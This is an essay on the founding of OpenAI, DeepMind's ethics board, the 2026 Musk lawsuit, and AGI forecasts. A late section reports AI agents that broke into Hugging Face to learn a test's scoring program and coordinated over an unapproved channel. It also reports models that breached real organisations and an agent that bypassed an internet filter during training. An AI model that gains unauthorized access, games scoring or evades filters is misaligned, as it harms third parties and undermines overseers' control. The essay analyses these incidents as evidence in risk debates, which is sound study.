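The five people in Altman's plan were himself, Musk, Bill Gates and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. A small committee of rich men is hard to reconcile with AI that belongs to everyone, but OpenAI never set it up. The billion dollars was more a pledge than money in hand. Musk had offered to cover whatever other donors didn't provide, but he gave $38 million in the early years, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026).

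Google remained the founders' main concern. On 22 February 2016, a month after DeepMind announced that its program had beaten a professional Go player, Musk told his colleagues to pay whatever it took to attract the best researchers. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if the company won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He may have been thinking of Hassabis's wish for a single team like the Manhattan Project, although Altman had used the same comparison.

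These emails became public in 2024, when Musk sued OpenAI and each side released messages that helped its case, so the selection is partisan. But the founders wrote them before they fell out, when they had no reason to mislead one another about Google. The emails are therefore better evidence of the founders' motives than what either side said in court ten years later.

### Musk's quarrel with Page

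In April 2026 Musk testified in his lawsuit that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who unfairly prefers his own species, and that this was why OpenAI exists. A story in which he founded OpenAI to protect humanity from Page was useful to Musk as a party to the case, because he wanted the court to find that he had given money for a charitable purpose.

But Musk didn't invent the insult for the trial. Tegmark, who was there, described the argument in his 2017 book, *Life 3.0*, years before the lawsuit. At a party that Musk and his wife gave in the Napa Valley in July 2015, Page and Musk debated the future of AI late into the night in front of a growing circle of guests. Cade Metz and his New York Times colleagues later told much the same story, and reported that Musk called the insult "the last straw".

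Page doesn't seem to have published his own account, so Tegmark's is the closest available to his side. In it, Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in the evolution of the cosmos, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. He worried that fear of AI would delay these benefits or lead to the military taking AI over. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. Musk had given Tegmark's institute $10 million that January, so Tegmark was not neutral, but he wrote about Page with admiration and treated his view as serious.

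According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, Page asked why machine consciousness would be worth less than human consciousness. This is a fair ethical question, but a dangerous machine might not be conscious, and Page's argument is no reason to welcome a successor of that kind.

The dates cast doubt on Musk's claim that the insult led to OpenAI. Tegmark and the New York Times date the argument to July 2015, after Altman had proposed the laboratory and Musk had agreed to the detailed plan. Isaacson describes a similar argument at Musk's birthday party in 2013, which would fit Musk's account better, but Isaacson relied heavily on Musk's cooperation. The two men may well have had the same argument more than once. The insult could have made Musk more determined, but Altman wrote the first email and had his own reasons for proposing the laboratory.

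Gold and Delouya report that the trial revealed Google's role in OpenAI's founding, and both sides in the lawsuit agreed that it mattered. OpenAI's lawyers said Musk had repeatedly pushed for a for-profit company to compete with Google. The two sides disputed whether Musk had given his money on the condition that OpenAI would remain a non-profit.

### The verdict of May 2026

Musk sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had "stolen a charity" by adding a for-profit business. He asked the court to order OpenAI to return more than $130 billion to its non-profit arm and to remove both men.

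On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a jury of nine took less than two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The time limit was three years, and OpenAI had argued that Musk could not claim for any harm before August 2021, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding.

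The trial ended without a decision on whether OpenAI had broken a promise. The jurors first had to decide whether Musk had brought his claims within the time limit. They found that he had not, so they followed the instructions on the verdict form and skipped the questions about what the founders had done. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. By mid-August he had not filed a notice of appeal, and the court was still dealing with separate claims about competition, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026). The emails and testimony are useful to historians, but the verdict neither confirms nor refutes Musk's account of why he helped to found OpenAI.

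### Whether a second laboratory reduced the danger

Altman and Musk made their public case in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy when OpenAI launched. Musk thought the best defence against the misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible, so that no person or small group would have far more power than everyone else. Page's views on digital life gave this argument some force. If one company leads in AI, its owner's opinions matter a lot, and an owner who regards machines as humanity's rightful successors may not try hard to prevent them from replacing people.

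In *Should AI Be Open?*, published within a week of OpenAI's announcement, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that if a machine could go very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and if making it safe was harder than making it work, publishing the design would help careless people as much as careful ones. In January 2016 a correspondent sent Musk the essay and warned that his approach might increase the risk. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, although sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruiting. Musk answered "Yup", so within three weeks of the announcement both men had privately accepted much of Alexander's objection.

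Even if OpenAI didn't give away its most powerful systems, it would still be a second laboratory, which could make AI either safer or more dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Google has no competitor and can test its first AGI for two years, which leaves a 5 per cent chance of a disastrous accident. If there is no accident, there is a 15 per cent chance that its owner misuses it. The total risk is about 19 per cent. A competitor close behind forces Google to cut testing to one year, which doubles the chance of an accident to 10 per cent. If the competitor also reduces the chance of misuse to 5 per cent, the total risk falls to 14.5 per cent. If it reduces the chance of misuse only to 12 per cent, the total rises to about 21 per cent.

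In 2015 nobody could estimate any of these numbers, but the benefit and the harm of a competitor both depend on how close it is to Google. A laboratory far behind Google would put little pressure on it to hurry but could also do little to limit its power, so OpenAI could only check Google by becoming good enough to race it.

The case for OpenAI also depended on how fast AI would improve, and was strongest if progress would be gradual enough for several projects to stay roughly level. In an intelligence explosion, a small lead could be decisive, so a second laboratory would add another possible winner without creating a lasting balance. Musk had told Edge a year earlier that something seriously dangerous might happen within five years, which fits poorly with an argument that works best when progress is slow.

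OpenAI's founders could answer that they hadn't started the competition, and Altman thought nobody could stop the development of AI. But they could have responded to Google's lead by using their money and fame to push for the regulation Altman had called for in March, or for stronger outside oversight of DeepMind. Either effort might have failed, but neither would have added a competitor. Shane Legg had warned in 2011 that alarm about AI could set off an arms race, and Musk's emails about DeepMind read like an early case of such alarm doing so. At that point, though, the two laboratories were competing mainly over salaries. On the day of the announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counter-offers to OpenAI's recruits, and he wanted to raise everyone's pay.

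OpenAI's founders also had to decide who would control it. In September 2017, when they were discussing a for-profit company, Sutskever wrote to Musk on behalf of himself and Brockman. He reminded Musk that they had started OpenAI to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Hassabis might create, and said it would be a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself. Musk left in 2018, according to OpenAI's lawyers because he had failed to get control.

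## How the promises and forecasts turned out, 2016 to 2026

Musk and Altman wanted OpenAI to act as an outside check on Google. DeepMind's founders had already tried to restrain the company from within, through the ethics board that Google promised them in January 2014 and a ban on military use of their technology. Twelve years later, Google still has not named the board's members, and it supplies AI models to the Pentagon for classified work.

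### The ethics board

The board first met on 14 August 2015, in a conference room outside Musk's office at SpaceX, according to three unnamed people who spoke to Metz and colleagues. Musk hosted the meeting and Larry Page attended, about a month after the two had argued over digital life. Musk had already agreed to Altman's detailed plan for a rival laboratory, so he was preparing to compete with the company whose technology the board was supposed to oversee.

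Some later accounts describe this as the board's only meeting. Metz and colleagues call it the first and don't say whether others followed.

Google and DeepMind gave one answer on the record in three years of requests about their AI ethics board, according to The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* In January 2016 Demis Hassabis told the newspaper that DeepMind had convened the board. He called it "an internal board" that discussed confidential matters, and said its main purpose so far was to educate its own members. The founders had reportedly demanded a very different board, one that was independent and had authority over AGI. When the newspaper later asked whether DeepMind stood by his statement, a spokesperson stressed the need for independent experts from outside AI, who would take time to learn about the field. DeepMind still did not name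 any members.

Nick Bostrom defended the silence. He told the Guardian that the board was meant for long-term questions, so quality mattered more than speed. He also said he knew of no other small company that had set up such a check on its buyer. That may justify a slow start, but hardly keeping the names secret. Lucid.AI, a Texan start-up that sold Douglas Lenat's Cyc, had a public six-person ethics board at the time.

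A stronger account of the board's powers appeared in 2019. 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google* summarises a profile in The Economist's magazine *1843*. A person familiar with the sale told the magazine that Google and DeepMind had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" the year before the sale. Under this contract, Google could not take control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own, and the ethics board would have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built.

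If that is right, the board had the legal power that forum readers doubted in 2014. But the claim comes from one unnamed source, and neither company has published the contract. The board's rumoured members included all three founders, who could hardly have overseen their own work independently. The two sides would also have needed an agreed test for when a system counted as AGI, or they could have argued indefinitely about whether the board's control had begun.

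DeepMind's health panel is easier to judge because its membership was public. The company set it up in 2016 to review its work with British hospitals, and its members included Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal The Lancet. The panel was to meet four times a year and publish an annual statement. Mustafa Suleyman promised that its members would be unpaid and free to speak publicly.

In 2018 Google moved DeepMind's health work to its own health division. The following spring it reportedly disbanded the panel that reviewed this work and could criticise DeepMind in public, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*. Less than a month earlier, Google had cancelled a new external council on AI after critics objected to some of its members.

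### The bid for independence

DeepMind's managers spent years asking Google for more independence. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profit groups. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), relying on the Wall Street Journal, reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, called off the talks in late April 2021. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the founders didn't think a single company should control such powerful AI. Google reportedly replied that the change made no sense after it had put so much money into DeepMind.

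Singh adds that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Such a board doesn't meet the condition the founders reportedly set in 2014.

The long negotiation also casts some doubt on the strongest account of the 2014 contract. If DeepMind already had secure control of any AGI it built, its managers had less reason to keep asking for a new legal structure, although they may have wanted protection for everything short of AGI. Either way, they had little to bargain with, because Google was paying for their researchers and computers. Hassabis had sold the company because a start-up couldn't afford either.

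In 2023, after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT surprised Google, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged DeepMind with Google Brain. NDTV's *Google Names Nobel Laurate Demis Hassabis To New AI Role* reports that Hassabis became chief executive of the combined group and Jeff Dean its chief scientist. Google DeepMind also describes the merger on its own website. Hassabis gained a much larger laboratory, but it was now responsible for Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. In 2014 outsiders could still ask whether Google was hiring for products or for AGI, but the merged group pursued both with the same models.

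Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026 and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who co-wrote the Atari paper, took over daily operations and reports to Pichai. Pichai said Hassabis could now give his full attention to "actively shaping the future of AGI", according to the Free Press Journal's *With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum*. NDTV reports that few people will work directly under Hassabis. Dean left Google at the same time to start a company with three senior researchers, including Quoc Le, who had built the cat network with him.

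Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, quotes an unnamed DeepMind engineer who called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend" towards absorption into Google. Google disputes that power is moving to California and says DeepMind keeps separate leadership and research autonomy. Nobody disputes that the man who now runs AGI development reports to Google's chief executive, although DeepMind's founders had wanted independent people to oversee AGI.

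### The ban on military use

After employees protested against a defence contract called Project Maven, Google promised in its 2018 AI Principles not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that promise in February 2025. Nolan reports that in April 2026 Google signed a deal that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose.

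More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to reconsider. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words", and Alex Turner of the safety team resigned in June over the deal. A group in the London office started a union drive in May. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through ACAS, the British conciliation service.

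OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar deals. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products.

The deal is much better documented than the promise DeepMind's founders obtained in 2014. The terms of the sale are still secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the ban was legally binding, or whether it covered models that DeepMind later built with Google Brain.

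### The dated forecasts

A forecast is easier to check than a secret contract if it names a date and an event that people would recognise. Many forecasts made between 2007 and 2015 named one or the other.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in October 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel, 2007 | If Google gets an AGI, it will have bought it | Google bought DeepMind and merged it with its own group; nobody has an agreed AGI | Undecided |
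| Norvig, 2007, half in jest | Human-level intelligence in 2030 | Not yet due | Undecided |
| Legg, 2011 | An impressive proto-AGI within eight years | The first serious candidate, Gato, came in 2022 | Missed |
| Legg, 2011 | An even chance of human-level AI by 2028 | Not yet due | Undecided |
| Allen and Greaves, 2011 | No singularity by 2045 | Not yet due | Undecided |
| Allen and Greaves, 2011 | Software will advance slowly because understanding intelligence keeps getting harder | Software advanced quickly without that understanding | Missed |
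| Müller and Bostrom's respondents, 2012–13 | An even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 | Not yet due | Undecided |
| Musk, 2014 | Something seriously dangerous within five years, ten at most | The ten years ended in 2024 with no agreed example | Too vague |
| Ng, 2015 | AI turning evil may be a problem in hundreds of years | No agreed meaning of "evil" | Too vague |
| Ng, 2015 | Nobody can work on that problem productively yet | Useful work appeared within two years | Missed |

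Goertzel's forecast may never be clearly confirmed or refuted. Google Brain, which Google built, and DeepMind, which it bought, both contributed people and methods to Gemini, so an AGI that grew out of Gemini would come partly from each.

Paul Allen and Mark Greaves were wrong about the "complexity brake", the mechanism they considered most important. Researchers have built programs that write fluent prose and working software by training large networks on text, and they still can't explain in detail how those networks do it.

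Andrew Ng's second claim failed quickly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Shane Legg, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, describes a way to train a program on a goal that nobody can write down. A person watches two short clips of the program's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network learns to predict these choices and supplies the reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons.

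Companies later used the same method to make chatbots helpful enough to sell. The researchers' safety work was productive, but it also sped up the technology they were trying to make safe, much as Legg had implied in 2011 with his "chicken and egg" remark.

### Gato and Legg's proto-AGI

Legg had forecast a proto-AGI by the end of 2019. By then, separate programs had learned rudimentary vision, hearing, movement and language, but no well-known system combined these abilities.

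DeepMind's Gato came closer. *A Generalist Agent* (2022), by Scott Reed, Konrad Żołna and colleagues, describes how Gato turns every kind of data into one sequence. Pieces of text become whole numbers below 32,000. The software sorts a robot's movement command, a value between −1 and 1, into one of 1,024 equal bins numbered from 32,000, so 0.25 becomes 32,640. Images enter as small square patches. A single network with about 1.2 billion weights learns to predict the next number in recorded sequences, many of which came from specialist programs that could already do the task. When a predicted number stands for a movement or a button press, the software carries it out.

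Gato could play Atari games, caption pictures, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm, all with the same weights. DeepMind's 2015 system had needed a separate network for each of its 49 games. Gato reached at least half of the expert's score on about 450 of 604 tasks.

Gato could not process sound, and it was weak at solving new problems, another ability Legg had expected of his proto-AGI. Reed and his colleagues left the Atari game *Boxing* out of its training, then let it practise the game, and what it had learned from other tasks gave it no clear advantage. By 2025, versions of Google's Gemini could take in speech and pictures and control robots. Legg's proto-AGI therefore arrived two to six years late, depending on how strictly one reads his description.

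For Legg, a machine that could carry its understanding from one game to another would be a sign that AGI itself was close. ARC-AGI-3, a test released in March 2026, measures something similar. It uses unfamiliar games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The best AI score at its release was about 0.5 per cent. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9 per cent with software that used memory features OpenAI had designed. The foundation said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. Even so, such a large rise in six months is the strongest evidence that Legg's sign is appearing.

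Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2023 that he still saw an even chance of AGI by 2028. In December 2025 he gave the same odds and date for what he calls minimal AGI, a machine that can do the mental tasks people typically can.

Legg made his forecast bolder by keeping the date. The log-normal curve he published in 2011 gave about a 63 per cent chance of human-level AI by the end of 2028, but about 43 of those points fell before the end of 2025. Once those years had passed without human-level AI, the curve gave only about a 35 per cent chance that it would arrive in the next three years. Legg put the chance at even, which means he saw the progress of those years as a reason for more confidence.

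### Agents that broke into outside systems

By 2026 companies were running agents that could write software, use the internet and work through long tasks with little supervision. Some of these agents broke into other people's systems.

The largest case began on 11 July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (2026). About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 joined the attack. METR judged that they did so mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

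This bears on the fourth premise of the risk argument, that most goals give a machine reasons to gain resources and resist shutdown. When a score decides success, knowing about the scoring program is useful to an agent in any task. The robot vacuum cleaner in the 2015 research agenda had the same fault.

But the agents were in a hacking test, so they had good reason to treat breaking in as acceptable. The case would be stronger evidence if they had broken in while doing an ordinary task, such as booking flights. It has little bearing on whether machines resist shutdown, because an agent can attack a server without trying to protect itself. It also does not test the third premise, that a capable machine may have almost any goal, because the agents were pursuing high scores, which the people running the test had asked for.

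On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that the company had configured wrongly. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that one model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems. The models had the skill to exploit the company's mistake, which supports the first premise, that machines can reach human ability, at least within computer security. Jaron Lanier could fairly say that people caused the breaches by carelessly connecting software to the real world, as Knight Capital did in 2012, although Knight's program was merely faulty.

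The incidents also help settle the old dispute between Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun over whether a machine needs an urge to dominate before it seeks power. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's agents had such an urge, yet they gained unauthorized access because it helped with the task, as Russell had expected. LeCun can still answer that the engineers had trained these systems to attack computers.

### The pauses and the calls to slow down

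OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traced the pause to an agent that got around a filter on internet addresses during training and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

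The pauses give some support to Eric Horvitz's 2015 prediction that people would keep control because they would be proactive. Developers saw a problem and stopped, even with competitors close behind. The pauses also show that people could shut down the systems of 2026, but the fourth premise concerns a machine capable enough to prevent a shutdown. Nor are the pauses evidence against Bostrom's treacherous turn, because a machine that was waiting until it could resist would also let its makers pause it.

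Detection was less reassuring. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

Company employees asked in an open letter for ways to pace development, and in September Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, published a similar appeal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman agreed, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". These statements aren't evidence for any of the four premises, since people may agree because they have read the same books. They are relevant to David Chalmers's guess that the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was a lack of will. Some of the people building the machines were willing to slow down, but each company had a reason to wait for the others.

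### Whether improvement feeds on itself

No measurements supported the second premise when Chalmers wrote. Some now do, though they come from a company with an interest in the result. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic wrote that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

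If machines take over 26 per cent of a laboratory's work and its staff move to the remaining 74 per cent, the laboratory can get through at most 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work as before. If machines took over 90 per cent, the limit would be ten times. Even then, an intelligence explosion would require each extra unit of research to keep producing enough improvement, a condition that Bostrom called low recalcitrance and that Anthropic's figure doesn't measure.

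The remaining work may also be the hardest. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both results. Two projects are a very small sample, but they suggest that choosing a good approach and judging the outcome were still bottlenecks in the summer of 2026, while engineering no longer was.

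### The sceptics and the forecasts of 2026

LeCun left Facebook's parent company to start his own, which is based on a different design, so he stands to benefit if large language models fail. He argues that a system trained mainly to predict text lacks a model of the physical world, so it can't plan by working out what its actions would cause. In *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), the French magazine Alliancy reports that he calls these models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

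Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the first successes of deep learning that neural networks are unreliable on problems unlike those in their training. He thinks they need to be combined with systems that follow explicit rules. In September 2026 he disputed that OpenAI's newest model was AGI. The gap between the model's two ARC-AGI-3 scores gives him some evidence, because a person doesn't need special software to play an unfamiliar game.

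LeCun and Marcus both dispute the first premise, mostly as it applies to one kind of machine. If they are right, AGI needs another invention and may be further off, but researchers could still make that invention. Their arguments also give little reason to worry less about the break-ins of 2026, which did not require human-level intelligence at every task.

Forecasts made in 2026 for the arrival of AGI spanned more than 20 years. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave about a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would build its successor with no human involvement. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and a fully general one in October 2032. The expert panel in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gave an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100 and a median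 arrival year of 2050 if it did come before then. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050.

That is later than the respondents of 2012–13 expected, despite a decade in which machines learned to write, program and solve research problems in mathematics. Much of the difference comes from the definition, because Müller and Bostrom had asked about a machine that does most jobs as well as a typical person, while the Institute asked about one that beats nine professionals in ten at every mainly non-physical occupation. The Institute also warned that its median expert seemed to be substantially underestimating how fast AI was improving on benchmarks.
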